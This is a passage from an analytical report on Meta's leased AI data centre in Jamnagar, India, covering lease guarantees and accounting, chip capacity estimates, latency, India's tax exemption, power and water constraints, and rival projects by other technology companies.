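Suppose Meta leaves after four years, when the agreed amount has fallen to $25 billion (an invented figure). Meta owes the venture $7 billion if the campus is then worth $18 billion, and nothing if it is worth $26 billion. This protection and the rent probably explain why S&P rated the venture's bonds A+, according to a news story that Invest24 reposted. The bonds still paid about 2.25 percentage points more than US government debt, a cost that Meta will probably bear through its rent.

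Meta estimates that it could lose up to $46 billion on Hyperion, far more than the $2.4 billion its stake was worth in March. The total includes that stake, the $12.3 billion of rent, the full $28 billion guarantee and roughly $3 billion that Meta still has to contribute. Meta would lose all of it only if it paid four years of rent and then left a campus that had become worthless. That is very unlikely, but Meta could plausibly lose several billion dollars.

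Meta doesn't consolidate the venture, meaning it leaves the venture's buildings and debts off its own balance sheet. Under the accounting rules, this depends partly on who controls the decisions that most affect the venture's financial results. Meta concluded that these were decisions about finding new tenants and selling buildings, which it doesn't control.

This is debatable. Meta manages the construction and the property, guarantees much of the value, and will be the only tenant, so no new tenants are needed while it stays. But the venture's investors depend heavily on what happens if Meta leaves. Meta acknowledged that the decision required "significant judgment".

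The Jamnagar deal looks simpler because Reliance is putting up the building itself and the announcements mention no joint ownership or guarantee. If there is no guarantee, Reliance takes the risk that the building will be worth little when the lease ends. In return, it would probably want a lease longer than four years or a higher rent.

### Do these deals hide what Meta owes?

Critics say Meta's main financial figures leave out too much. Capex of about $140 billion this year and long-term debt of $81 billion do not include the $355.7 billion of leases. Wall Street strategist Larry McDonald, cited by 金融界, says Meta's financing outside the balance sheet has grown from about $35 billion to $600 billion.

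That comparison may exaggerate the growth. Meta's leases alone came to $35.3 billion in early 2025, while the $600 billion is close to the June 2026 total for leases and other contracts combined. If McDonald used those figures, the later one includes contracts that the earlier one leaves out. Still, leases alone have grown tenfold since early 2025.

BTW Media points out that leases that haven't begun are not current debt or money Meta has spent, and they don't show that the data centres are working. Similarly, a tenant whose lease starts next year doesn't owe rent today, and normally wouldn't owe it if the landlord never finished the flat.

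Meta would pay the $355.7 billion in rent over many years, so comparing it directly with the company's debt is also misleading. If Meta paid it evenly over 20 years, the rent would come to about $18 billion a year, or 15% of the cash from its operations in 2025. At 5% interest, those payments would have a present value of roughly $220 billion, which is a fairer figure to compare with the debt but still more than two and a half times as large.

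Meta publishes these obligations every quarter, so "hidden" is the wrong word for them. The critics have a better case on Hyperion. The $12.3 billion covers only the first four years, and at the same rent Meta would pay about $62 billion if it stayed for 20. Meta also records no liability for the guarantee because it considers a payment unlikely. It discloses both in the notes, but investors have to estimate the possible costs themselves.

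Investors reacted to the latest figures. On 22 October Meta's shares fell by as much as 7.1%, according to 信報's *Meta未來支出承諾激增至8250億美元 股價瀉逾7%*. The price of insuring its debt against default rose to a record 119.3 basis points, or about $119,000 a year for every $10 million of debt. The spending commitments may have been only part of the reason, because Meta had reported negative free cash flow and announced its new non-voting shares the day before, and a judge had ordered it to pay $25 billion.

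In July an analyst asked Li how investors should think about these obligations. Li replied that the ventures let Meta reconsider its needs every four years and that the guarantees shrink over time. This is an advantage over owning a building, but its value depends on why Meta wants to leave. If Meta's own AI products failed while other companies still needed data centres, the campus would keep most of its value and Meta could leave cheaply. If demand for AI fell everywhere, the campus would be worth much less and Meta would owe more under the guarantee.

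Li's argument also applies to only a small part of what Meta has signed, because Hyperion's initial leases make up about 3% of the $355.7 billion. By contrast, the $68 billion of leases from July run for 18 to 20 years, according to BTW Media. Meta could try to sublet those buildings or sell the computing power, but it would have to accept the market price.

On Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), Zuckerberg said that in the worst case the company would slow new construction while it grew into what it had built. Meta can still do that at sites it owns and hasn't started building on, but not at a building that a landlord is already putting up under a signed lease. Slowing construction is therefore an option for less of Meta's future capacity than it was a year ago.

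## What 168 megawatts adds to Meta's computing fleet

The Jamnagar data centre is small next to what Meta is building in the United States. Its 168 MW is about a sixth of a gigawatt, and Meta plans at least four American campuses of roughly a gigawatt or more.

### Meta's biggest American sites

| Site | Planned size | Timing | Jamnagar's 168 MW as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperion, Louisiana | 5 GW | First leases begin in 2029, complete in 2036 | 3.4% |
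| Prometheus, Ohio | About 1 GW or more | First phase complete by October 2026 | 17% or less |
| Lebanon, Indiana | 1 GW | Opens in late 2027 or early 2028 | 17% |
| El Paso, Texas | 1 GW | Under construction in July 2026 | 17% |

Meta originally planned 2 GW for Hyperion, according to ServerNews' *5 ГВт за $50 млрд* (2026). In July 2026 it raised the planned size to 5 GW and the budget from $10 billion to $50 billion, according to *Meta reaches $50 billion investment in 5-gigawatt Louisiana data center* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The $10 billion figure dates from 2024, and Meta's joint venture for the campus already had development costs of $27 billion, so the increase is less sudden than it looks. The new budget comes to $10 million per megawatt, less than the cost per megawatt of El Paso's buildings and power equipment, so it almost certainly excludes the servers.

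Hyperion should be complete in 2036, according to 李 in *Meta再砸400亿美元，加码路易斯安那州数据中心*. Jamnagar is due eight years earlier, in 2028, but Hyperion is also much larger. In March the local electricity company, Entergy, applied to build another 4.5 GW of power plants and storage for the campus, enough for almost 27 sites the size of Jamnagar.

Prometheus is much further along. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta turned an ordinary data centre site in New Albany, Ohio, which was running web traffic two years earlier, into a cluster of hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Some are in older buildings and others are in structures that Meta can put up quickly. Meta trained its Muse models on the first phase and plans to expand the cluster to about a million GPUs.

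Meta doesn't appear to publish the total capacity of its data centres, so outsiders can't calculate Jamnagar's exact share. The closest available figure is a target to build "tens of gigawatts" this decade, which AI Infra Summit's speaker biography *Santosh Janardhan* gives for Meta Compute, an initiative that Meta's head of infrastructure co-leads. If that means 20 GW, Jamnagar's 168 MW would be 0.8% of the target. Building 20 GW evenly from the start of 2026 to the end of 2030 would mean adding 168 MW every 15 days.

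### Data centres outside the United States

Jamnagar looks much larger when compared only with Meta's data centres abroad. Meta owns data centres in Sweden, Denmark, Ireland and Singapore. The Singapore site was planned at 150 MW when Meta announced it in 2018, slightly less than the first phase in Jamnagar. Wallstreetcn reported in July 2026 that Meta would spend around $10 billion on its first data centre in Canada.

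Meta may have another lease in India, about three times the size of the Jamnagar deal. Outlook Business' *Meta, Sify Technologies to Set Up Gigantic 500MW Data Centre in Vizag* reports that Meta will lease 500 MW from Sify, an Indian technology company, in the east-coast city of Visakhapatnam.

The reported 500 MW is better treated as a possible lease than as part of Meta's fleet. Meta called Jamnagar its first AI-enabled data centre in India and didn't mention Visakhapatnam. Sify's reported cost of ₹15,266 crore, about $1.6 billion, is also strangely low for 500 MW. It works out to a little over $3 million per megawatt, compared with $14 million at El Paso. At the $10 million per megawatt assumed earlier for Jamnagar, the money would pay for about 160 MW. Sify may be planning to spend it on a first phase, or on buildings without most of the electrical equipment.

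### How many chips would fit

The number of accelerators a site can run is its power divided by the power each accelerator needs. That second figure includes the chip's own consumption and a share of the power used by ordinary processors, networking, storage and cooling.

Prometheus uses Nvidia's GB200 system, in which 72 GPUs work together as one accelerator. The standard version draws roughly 130 kilowatts, or 1.8 kilowatts per GPU. Meta's version needs somewhat more because it has one CPU per GPU instead of one for every two. Network switches and storage elsewhere in the building bring the total to about 2 kilowatts per GPU before cooling.

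If the 168 MW is for computing alone, Meta could run about 84,000 of these GPUs. If it covers the whole site, Meta could run about 65,000, because each GPU would need 2.6 kilowatts in total at the power usage effectiveness of 1.3 used earlier.

| Power per accelerator before cooling | 168 MW for computing alone | 168 MW for the whole site |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kilowatt | 168,000 | 129,000 |
| 2 kilowatts | 84,000 | 65,000 |
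| 3 kilowatts | 56,000 | 43,000 |

The range is wide because Meta probably hasn't decided which chips it will install in 2028. Nvidia's newer chips tend to use more power, so the site could run fewer of them, but each would do more work. Meta also designs its own chips for ranking and advertising, and these could use less power. The table assumes the site holds only accelerators, so the numbers would fall if Meta used part of it for ordinary servers.

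Meta's plans for Prometheus provide a rough check on these figures. If its million planned GPUs shared exactly 1 GW, each would get only 1 kilowatt, which isn't enough for a GB200. At 2 kilowatts each, they would need 2 GW before cooling, so "gigawatt-scale" probably means well over one gigawatt at full size. Jamnagar's 84,000 GPUs would be about a twelfth of the number planned for Prometheus.

### Why the biggest training runs need one large cluster

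Training a large model is hard to divide between distant sites because the chips have to keep exchanging results. Each chip processes part of the training data and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The chips then combine their changes before starting the next step, so all of them have to wait for the slowest.

Very large models need even more communication, because one chip can't hold the whole model. Suppose a model has 100 layers and engineers split each layer across several chips. If the chips swap results four times per layer, they make 400 exchanges in every training step. Within a rack, the delay might be 0.005 milliseconds per exchange, or 2 milliseconds per step. If half the chips were in Ohio and half in Jamnagar, about 13,000 km away, each exchange would take at least 65 milliseconds, and the chips would spend at least 26 seconds of each step waiting.

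Engineers would avoid such a split by keeping the most frequent exchanges inside a rack and letting distant groups of chips combine their changes less often. Companies can therefore train one model across several sites, but it is easier when the sites are close and have very fast links. Prometheus itself spans several buildings, connected by miles of fibre into what Lee and colleagues call "a single machine".

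Breakdowns are another problem, since a fault in one server can slow or stop the whole job. While training Muse Wonder, Meta had about one interruption for every 47,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour). At that rate, a job on 100,000 GPUs would stop about every 28 minutes. Meta has since improved the figure to more than 54,000 GPU-hours, but a job on a million GPUs would still stop about every three minutes. Meta kept more than 85% of its computing time productive in the main training runs, which suggests it recovers quickly.

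Jamnagar could still train models. In 2024 Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on up to 16,000 GPUs, far fewer than would fit at Jamnagar, although those GPUs were older and less powerful. The site could also retrain the smaller models that rank posts and ads, or run experiments before Meta commits Prometheus to a large training run.

Jamnagar would also suit part of reinforcement learning, a type of training that has a model attempt many tasks and then strengthens whatever worked. Much of the computing goes into producing the attempts, and chips can work on different attempts independently. Jamnagar could generate attempts and send the results to Ohio, where Meta would use them to update the model.

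### Work that Meta can spread out

Inference is much easier to divide, because different users' questions are usually unrelated. A group of 72 GPUs can answer someone in Pune while the group beside it answers someone in Nairobi, and the two groups don't need to communicate. A site with 84,000 GPUs would have about 1,170 such groups. If one broke down, Meta would lose less than 0.1% of the site's capacity and could send new questions to the other groups.

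Ranking and advertising are similar in this respect. Instagram can choose the next posts for one person without waiting to finish choosing posts for anyone else. But it needs recent information about that person and millions of posts and ads, so Meta has to keep constantly updated copies at each site. This is a reason to have a few dozen large sites rather than thousands of tiny ones, but not to put everything in one place.

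The companies haven't disclosed which workloads Jamnagar will run, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Taps Reliance for First India AI Data Center* (2026). Santosh Janardhan, Meta's head of infrastructure, told the Economic Times, an Indian newspaper, that training, inference and serving Meta's apps were all possible there, without committing to any of them, according to AskFuzz's *Meta's Santosh Janardhan on India's AI growth strategy*, a summary of three interviews he gave to Indian media.

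That flexibility makes sense for a building that should outlast several generations of chips. Still, inference, ranking and advertising seem the most likely main uses, because Meta will have several much larger clusters for frontier training by the end of the decade.

### How much distance slows an answer

For a user in Delhi, each data round trip to a site in Jamnagar takes at least 110 milliseconds less than one to Virginia. Whether the user notices depends on how long the rest of the request takes.

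Cutting a tenth of a second from a ten-second chatbot answer saves about 1% of the time. The saving could be slightly more noticeable at the start, where it would shorten a half-second wait for the first word to 0.4 seconds.

Opening a feed is different because the whole process is short. If Instagram needs 300 milliseconds to choose the posts, the user in Delhi would wait about 420 milliseconds for a result from Virginia but only about 310 for one from Jamnagar, about a quarter less.

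Meta already has a data centre in Singapore, which may be a better comparison than Virginia. A round trip from Delhi to Singapore takes at least 41 milliseconds, so moving the work from Singapore to Jamnagar would save about 30 milliseconds, or 9% of the wait. Actual times are longer because cables don't follow straight lines, but the improvement over Singapore is still much smaller than the improvement over Virginia.

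Videos and photos would gain even less, because Meta already keeps copies of popular ones on servers around India, some at unusually large sites that Janardhan calls "mega PoPs" (points of presence). A Reel can start playing from a nearby server even if a computer in another country chose it.

AI agents could benefit in a different way, by being closer to the websites they use. If Muse compared prices on an Indian shopping site with servers in India, and had to contact the site 20 times in a row, the distance would add at least 2.4 seconds from a server in Virginia and perhaps 0.2 seconds from Jamnagar. But someone who has given an agent a task that takes several minutes probably won't care about two seconds.

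### Project Waterworth

Meta presents the data centre together with Project Waterworth, its planned undersea cable. The cable will run more than 50,000 km and connect the United States, India, Brazil and South Africa, according to CIO Insider.

Outlook Business reports that Waterworth will come ashore at the Sify site in Visakhapatnam. That is nearly 1,500 km from Jamnagar, on the opposite coast, so traffic from that landing would have to cross India overland. The extra distance would add about 7.5 milliseconds in each direction, which hardly matters for most uses.

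Meta said in 2025 that the Waterworth cable would take several years, and its announcement of the Jamnagar lease did not say when the cable would open. The data centre could easily open first and use existing cables.

Sending AI answers abroad wouldn't require a new cable. A 500-word answer is about 3,000 bytes of text, so sending a million of them every second would take about 24 gigabits per second, a tiny part of what a modern undersea cable can carry.

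A cable is much more useful for copying data between sites. Moving a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of training data to Jamnagar would take more than nine days at 10 gigabits per second but about two hours at one terabit per second. Waterworth would also be a spare route if another cable broke.

Tech Times' *Meta Lands First India AI Data Center* (2026) describes the data centre, the cable and Meta's joint venture with Reliance as three layers of one system for India, though neither company has said that the joint venture will run its models in Jamnagar. Unless the venture finds a great many customers, it needs far less computing than 168 MW can support.

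### Serving India or serving the world

Data Center Map calls India Meta's largest market for both Facebook users and AI usage. Meta doesn't publish a total for its apps there, but press reports usually put WhatsApp's Indian users at more than 500 million. Estimates from 2025 based on Meta's advertising tools put Facebook and Instagram at around 400 million each. Many people use all three, so adding these numbers would count them more than once.

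Meta's Indian users alone could keep Jamnagar busy. Meta's four big American campuses total about 8 GW, or 2.2 watts for each of the 3.6 billion people who use its apps daily. At that rate, 500 million Indians would need 1.1 GW, more than six times what Jamnagar will have. The comparison is crude because much of the American capacity is for training models that people everywhere will use.

But when chips are scarce, Meta has a financial reason to use some of those in India for work from elsewhere. Advertisers pay much less to reach someone in India than someone in the United States, so an hour of computing will often earn Meta more if it is used to rank ads for Americans or answer a paying business customer.

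Janardhan told the Economic Times and the business news site Moneycontrol in interviews that Meta's data centres in India serve a global network and not just the local market, according to AskFuzz. Zuckerberg said in the companies' announcements that the site would "help us scale our AI infrastructure globally".

These statements fit how Meta already works. A post from Brazil can appear in an Indian user's feed, and the model that ranks it may have been trained on data from people in dozens of countries. The two purposes conflict only when the site is full and Meta has to choose which requests to handle first. It would then most likely favour feeds, ads and conversations for people in and around India, who benefit from the shorter distance, and delay less urgent work from other countries.

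The first phase may also be a trial. Janardhan compared the project to "pipe cleaning", which he explained as doing a first project, learning what works and then scaling up. AskFuzz also reports that the facility could expand to 1 GW and that Meta's arrangement with Reliance isn't exclusive. At 2 kilowatts per accelerator, a gigawatt for computing would power half a million accelerators, enough for a very large training cluster.

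An expansion to 1 GW is far from certain. Reliance originally planned about 1 GW for the entire campus, so it would need to build well beyond that or give Meta most of the space.

Santosh Janardhan won't be running Meta's infrastructure when the Jamnagar site opens. Quasim (2026), in *Meta's Indian American infrastructure chief Santosh Janardhan to step down*, reports that he will leave the company in 2027 and that Dave Brown will succeed him. Brown will probably have more influence over which chips go into the site, and what they are used for, than anyone who negotiated the lease.

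## Why foreign companies are placing AI data centres in India

India is one of the cheapest places in the world to build a data centre, and it offers foreign companies a tax exemption until 2047. Both help, but Meta more likely chose India because it is short of computing power and India gives it another place to build. Servers cost about the same everywhere, and the exemption suits cloud companies better than it suits Meta.

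India's data centre industry is still small. Cushman & Wakefield (2026), a property consultancy, puts its operating capacity at 1.6 GW, with another 3.1 GW under construction or planned. The 168 MW in Jamnagar would increase operating capacity by about a tenth. Construction World's *India Data Centre Pipeline Reaches 3.1 GW* gives a vacancy rate of 12.9% at the end of 2025, so only around 200 MW was vacant nationwide. Meta would have been very unlikely to find 168 MW of that in one building suited to AI chips.

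About 90% of India's data centre capacity is in Bengaluru, Chennai, Mumbai and the Delhi region, according to KPMG's *India data centre opportunity* (2026). New projects are moving to smaller cities such as Jamnagar, where developers find more land, better access to power and help from state governments.

### Cheap buildings, ordinary server prices

Cushman & Wakefield estimates that data centres typically cost $7.4 million per megawatt to build in India, compared with $9.6 million in Malaysia and $16 million in Japan, according to DataCenterNews Asia Pacific. An index by the consultancy Turner & Townsend ranks Mumbai as the second-cheapest of 52 markets, at $6.64 million per megawatt, according to Rediff Money's *India* (2025).

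The saving looks much smaller once servers are included. The table uses the earlier estimate of $25 million per megawatt for servers and network equipment, and Meta's El Paso project as the US example.

| Cost per megawatt | India | Malaysia | El Paso, Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, power and cooling | $7.4 million | $9.6 million | $14 million |
| Servers and network equipment | $25 million | $25 million | $25 million |
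| Total | $32.4 million | $34.6 million | $39 million |

The building costs 47% less in India than in El Paso, but the overall cost is only 17% lower. Even the 17% is probably an overestimate, because El Paso is an AI site and the Asian figures are for typical data centres. At the $10 million per megawatt assumed earlier for Jamnagar, India's advantage over El Paso falls to about 10%.

Electrical and cooling equipment also costs much the same everywhere. KPMG's *Benchmarking CapEx and OpEx in the Global Data Centre Market* (2026) finds that construction costs 26% more in Britain than in Spain, but that equipment prices differ by only 8% between Europe's most expensive and cheapest markets. India's advantage comes mostly from cheaper construction. In Jamnagar, that saving goes to Reliance first, and Meta benefits only if Reliance charges a lower rent.

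Cheap labour matters less after the site opens. KPMG puts the average staff cost of a 30 MW American data centre at about $4 million a year. At the same rate, staff for 168 MW would cost about $22 million. If Indian staff cost a quarter as much, the saving would be about $17 million a year, or 2% of the estimated yearly depreciation on the servers.

Finding qualified staff may be harder than paying them. India trains many engineers, but few people anywhere have run liquid-cooled AI racks. Reliance at least employs people at its Jamnagar refinery who keep pumps and high-voltage equipment running day and night.

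Cheap land is a weak reason for Meta to choose India. TNW's *Meta signs its first India data-centre deal* lists cheaper land among the country's attractions, and land there is surely cheaper than in northern Virginia, where data centre plots have sold for millions of dollars an acre. But Meta builds its biggest campuses in places like rural Louisiana, where land is also cheap. If a 168 MW site needed 50 acres at $100,000 an acre, the land would cost $5 million, a tiny part of the project's total cost.

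### What electricity costs and how soon it arrives

Ordinary grid power in India isn't especially cheap. Factories commonly pay around ₹7 to ₹9 per kilowatt-hour (roughly 7.5 to 9.5 cents), partly because their bills subsidise farmers and households. The average American industrial price is 8 to 9 cents, and Malaysia's average tariff is about 11 cents.

India has an advantage in new solar power. Developers have won auctions at about ₹2.5 per kilowatt-hour, or less than 3 US cents. Using batteries to supply power at night as well raises the cost to perhaps 4 to 5 cents, before delivery. At 5 cents instead of 8.5, a site using 1.47 billion kilowatt-hours a year would save about $51 million annually. This is more than it could save through lower staff costs, though a supplier like Reliance may keep part of the saving.

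Companies also care about how long they must wait for a grid connection. In 2024 the utility that serves northern Virginia warned developers that very large sites could wait up to seven years. Malaysia's national utility advertises a fast track of about 12 months. India has no comparable national figure because much depends on the state and the nearest substation. A developer with its own power line, as Reliance plans to have, can avoid some of the wait.

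TNW attributes companies' move to India partly to strained American and European power grids. That explanation is only partly convincing for Meta, because its Indiana campus should take no longer to build than the Jamnagar site. Still, building in India lets Meta add capacity without using up another American site.

### The tax exemption until 2047

A foreign company usually pays Indian tax on its business profits only if it has a taxable presence in the country, known as a permanent establishment. An office or equipment can count as one. *Rewiring digital nexus* (Vasudevan, Bharadwaj and Manaktala, 2026) describes a 2007 case in which a Delhi tribunal found that the travel-booking company Galileo had a permanent establishment because it supplied terminals to Indian travel agents and effectively controlled them. In 2018 another authority reached a similar conclusion about Mastercard's machines,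 even though an Indian subsidiary owned them.

Servers in India could create a tax bill that servers in Singapore would not. Business Standard reported before the 2026 budget that foreign companies operating or leasing data centres in India might face a 35% tax rate, compared with 22% for domestic companies. If the authorities attributed $100 million of a company's profit to its Indian servers, the company would owe $35 million at that rate.

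The 2026 budget removed this risk for companies that meet certain conditions. The exemption runs from tax year 2026–27 to 2046–47, according to Press Information Bureau's *Budget 2026–27 Sets the Stage for India as a Global Hub* (2026), the government's own explainer. It ends on 31 March 2047, almost 19 years after the Jamnagar site is due. The original conditions were:

- The government had to name both the foreign company and the data centre in official notices.
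- An Indian company had to own and operate the data centre.
- The foreign company could not own or operate any of the data centre's physical infrastructure or resources.
- The foreign company had to make all its sales to users in India through an Indian reseller.
- The foreign company had to keep and supply whatever information the tax rules required.

In August parliament made the exemption easier to get. Lok Sabha's *The Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026* (2026), as introduced in the lower house, drops the official notices and lets the Indian operator lease the data centre instead of owning it. The bill became law on 17 August and applies from 1 April 2026, according to India Briefing's *India’s Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Act 2026 Explained* (2026).

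The government argued that information from the companies would be enough to police the exemption, in answers reprinted in TaxGuru's *FAQs — The Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026*. But the new law also lets the government set further conditions for data centres through rules, so companies still face some uncertainty. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, had argued against "an approval heavy scheme", IANS's *Tax amendment bill a positive step for data centre ecosystem* (2026) reports.

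India still taxes the Indian companies involved. Reliance would pay tax on its profit from the lease, and an Indian reseller would pay tax on its own. Finance minister Nirmala Sitharaman defended the exemption in parliament as strictly conditional, according to Digital Terminal's *Lok Sabha Passes Finance Bill Backing $70 Billion Data Centre Investment Push*.

The exemption can't be the main reason for the data centre boom. According to the government's February 2026 explainer, nearly $70 billion of investment was already under way, and companies must have decided on most of that before the budget. The exemption may have more influence on the further $90 billion of investment they had announced but not begun.

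### Whether Meta qualifies

The exemption isn't limited to foreign cloud companies, although the government's explainer describes it as a benefit for them. The clause, which TaxGuru reproduces, covers any foreign company's income "by way of procuring data centre services" and doesn't mention cloud computing. Nasscom also expects it to help other foreign companies with workloads in India. So Meta isn't excluded just because it runs its own apps rather than selling cloud services.

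The bigger problem is the servers. Meta will probably buy the ones in Jamnagar, but the exemption requires that it own none of the data centre's "resources", and the law's definition of data centre services includes servers as part of the infrastructure. On a plain reading, a foreign Meta company that owned the servers would not qualify. Vasudevan and colleagues warn of complications in this situation, but do not say that a company would lose the exemption.

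Meta might solve this by having an Indian subsidiary lease the building, buy the servers and sell computing to the rest of the group. The August change seems to allow that, because the Indian operator no longer has to own the data centre. Under a rule known as a safe harbour, the tax authorities would accept a profit margin of 15% on the subsidiary's costs without a detailed check.

Based on the earlier estimates, the subsidiary's yearly costs would be about $1.12 billion: $200 million for rent, $850 million for server depreciation and $74 million for electricity. A 15% margin on those costs would give it a taxable profit of $169 million. At a rate of 22%, it would pay $37 million in tax, a noticeable cost but one Meta would know in advance.

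Dani, Chowdhury and Kapoor (2026) warn in *Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026* that a foreign company with significant control over servers in India could still have a permanent establishment there, and could then lose the exemption. This may apply to Meta, whose engineers in California will presumably decide what runs on the Jamnagar machines, whoever owns them.

The rule about resellers is easier for Meta to meet. The relevant sales are probably of advertising, business messaging and subscriptions. Meta already resells advertising to Indian businesses through a local subsidiary. But the condition covers "all sales", so Meta would have to ensure that Indian customers didn't buy other services directly from a foreign part of the group.

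It is also unclear how much of Meta's income the exemption would cover. A cloud company's income from renting out servers in India clearly comes from those servers, but Instagram's income from showing an ad also depends on the advertiser, the app and the user's attention. Vasudevan and colleagues argue that subscription income from platforms and streaming services may fall partly outside the exemption for this reason, and the argument seems at least as strong for advertising.

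Meta could probably qualify for some relief with careful planning. Its claim would be stronger if it used the site to sell access to its AI models, since that is close to a cloud service. Reliance Industries cited India's policy framework when it announced the deal but did not say that Meta would claim the exemption. The deal came two months before parliament relaxed the conditions, so Meta is unlikely to have relied on the looser terms.

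### Cheaper loans and help from Gujarat

In 2022 India's finance ministry added data centres with at least 5 MW of computing capacity to its list of infrastructure. The listing gives developers easier access to long-term loans, including from abroad, on the terms available for roads and power plants. On a $1.68 billion loan, an interest rate one percentage point lower would save the developer $16.8 million in the first year. Reliance can already borrow cheaply, so the listing probably helps smaller developers more.

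Indian states also compete for data centres. Gujarat's policy for 2026–29 offers faster approvals and incentives lasting 20 years, and requires developers to use green power, according to India Briefing's *Gujarat Launches Data Center Policy 2026-2029 to Attract Hyperscale Investments* (2026). The policy also includes capital subsidies and help with power tariffs and taxes. A capital subsidy would go to whoever pays for the building, so in Jamnagar it would help Meta only by lowering its rent.

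American companies wanted more than this, and during trade talks they asked India for easier access to land and power, tax incentives and an end to import duties on equipment such as switchgear, according to Business Standard. These requests suggest that companies still face obstacles to building in India.

### What has to stay in India

Indian law does not generally require Meta to keep its users' data in the country. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 lets companies send personal data abroad unless the government restricts transfers to a particular country.

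There are two important exceptions. Since 2018 India's central bank has required companies to store payment data only in India, and WhatsApp had to comply before it could launch its payment service there. Under rules published in November 2025, the government can also classify companies that handle a lot of sensitive data as "significant data fiduciaries" and order them to keep specified kinds of personal data in India. Meta is an obvious candidate.

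Storing payment records doesn't require a 168 MW data centre. If WhatsApp handled 100 million payments a month and each record took up 1,000 bytes (both figures are invented for illustration), a month of records would fill 100 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop.

A broad order under the 2025 rules would be much more serious, because if Meta could no longer send Indian users' activity data abroad, it would have to use servers in India to select the posts and ads they see. The Jamnagar data centre would then be very valuable, though probably too small. The government hasn't issued such an order for social media data. The possibility of one gives Meta a reason to want some capacity in India, but it doesn't explain why Meta needs this much now.

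### A grid that loses power and runs on coal at night

India's electricity production grew faster than almost any other country's between 2022 and 2025, but its network loses 14.2% of the power it carries, according to Construction World. At that rate, power stations would need to generate about 196 MW to deliver 168 MW. Supplying a data centre directly from a high-voltage line would waste much less, because most losses happen on the local wires to homes and small businesses.

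A shortage of transmission lines is a bigger problem for renewable power. In 2025 grid operators repeatedly told solar farms in Rajasthan to reduce their midday output because the lines couldn't carry it all. Some of the projects in Meta's separate clean-energy contracts are in that state.

Electricity supply is a problem after sunset, when solar panels stop generating but demand stays high because people get home and turn on their air conditioners. Coal still generates about 70% of India's electricity. A data centre that relies on the grid adds to evening demand every night of the year. Batteries are getting cheap enough to help, but by 2025 India had installed very few relative to the size of its solar industry.

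### Water and local objections

India has about 18% of the world's people and 4% of its fresh water. If all 3.1 GW of planned data centres used evaporative cooling, they would use about 110 million litres of water a day, based on the earlier estimate for Jamnagar. That would supply roughly 800,000 city residents at India's planning standard of 135 litres per person per day.

That is small for a country of 1.4 billion, but the data centres won't be spread evenly. A large site in a dry city could compete with households for water in May, just before the monsoon. Coastal sites can use seawater, as Reliance plans to do, but Delhi and Bengaluru are inland.

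People have also objected that data centres bring few permanent jobs. In 2025 the Human Rights Forum, an Indian civil liberties group, opposed a Google project near Visakhapatnam, citing the lack of jobs as well as water and power use. State ministers replied that the project would attract other businesses and create far more work indirectly.

The objectors are right that data centres create few direct jobs. One KPMG interviewee said that keeping one person on shift all year takes four employees. A site with 40 people present at all times would therefore employ about 160, very few for a building that costs more than a billion dollars. Whether other businesses will follow is harder to predict, since AI companies can use a data centre from anywhere.

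Meta's promise to cover the Jamnagar data centre's water and energy costs addresses the fear that local customers will subsidise it. Paying for water doesn't increase the supply, so desalination is the better response to concerns about water. Business Standard's *Govt assuages concerns over impact on water supplies amid data centre surge* (2026) reports that the central government also tried to calm these concerns in September.

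### Imported chips and American export rules

India doesn't make advanced AI accelerators, so companies have to import nearly all of them. The 2026 budget set aside ₹1,000 crore, about $106 million, for the next stage of the national semiconductor programme. The servers for Jamnagar alone could cost 40 times as much. The programme mainly supports chip-making equipment, materials, design and training, and it won't replace Nvidia's products by 2028.

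The United States can restrict exports of these chips and has come close to doing so for India. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have limited how many advanced chips most countries, including India, could import. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply.

Meta would have coped with that rule better than an Indian company. Large American companies could have applied for a special status that let them place up to 7% of their AI computing power in any one country on the restricted list. To keep the 168 MW first phase within that limit, Meta would have needed at least 2.4 GW in total, which its four big American campuses alone should easily exceed. A 1 GW expansion in Jamnagar would have required more than 14 GW in total, so a similar rule in future would be more likely to block the expansion than the first phase.

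### Close to the border with Pakistan

Jamnagar is about 200 km from Pakistan. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, India closed Jamnagar's airport and many others in the north and west. Reliance's refinery is an obvious target in a longer war, and a data centre in the same city would be at risk even if it were not a target itself.

Meta can limit disruption to its services by keeping copies of its data elsewhere and sending users' requests to Singapore or Europe if the site fails. But billions of dollars of servers would be hard to replace, and insurance policies often exclude war.

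Damage to undersea cables is a more likely problem. Much of the traffic between western India and Europe passes through the Red Sea, where several cables broke in September 2025, slowing internet connections in India. If that happened again, Jamnagar could keep serving Indian users over land, but Meta would have less capacity to move data between the site and the rest of its network.

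## How the deal changes competition among large technology companies in India

Google, Microsoft and Amazon compete to rent computing power to Indian companies. The Jamnagar lease hardly affects that competition, because Meta will use the site for its own apps and AI. The lease matters more to the Indian conglomerates that want American technology companies as tenants. Reliance now has Meta, while Adani is building for Google and Tata for OpenAI.

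### The main projects

Google has the biggest single project. In April it broke ground on three campuses around Visakhapatnam, part of a $15 billion investment that also covers fibre-optic cables and clean energy (Google, 2026). AdaniConneX (Adani's data centre venture) and Nxtra (part of the phone company Airtel) will lead construction of the buildings.

OpenAI will be the first customer of HyperVault, the data centre business of Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian IT company. Microsoft and Amazon have run data centres in India for about a decade and are adding to them.

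| Company | Place | Power | Money | Indian partner | Owned or leased | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Visakhapatnam | About 1 GW | $15 billion, 2026–2030 | AdaniConneX and Nxtra | Google subsidiary has the land, partners build | Under construction, first phase due in 2028 |
| Microsoft | Hyderabad, Pune, Mumbai and Chennai | Undisclosed | $17.5 billion, 2026–2029 | None in Hyderabad | Owned in Hyderabad | Running since 2015, with a Hyderabad expansion due in 2026 |
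| Amazon | Mumbai and Hyderabad | Undisclosed | $12.7 billion for cloud by 2030 | None in Hyderabad | Owned in Hyderabad | Running since 2016 |
| OpenAI | Unclear | 100 MW, possibly 1 GW later | Undisclosed | Tata | Customer of Tata | No opening date |
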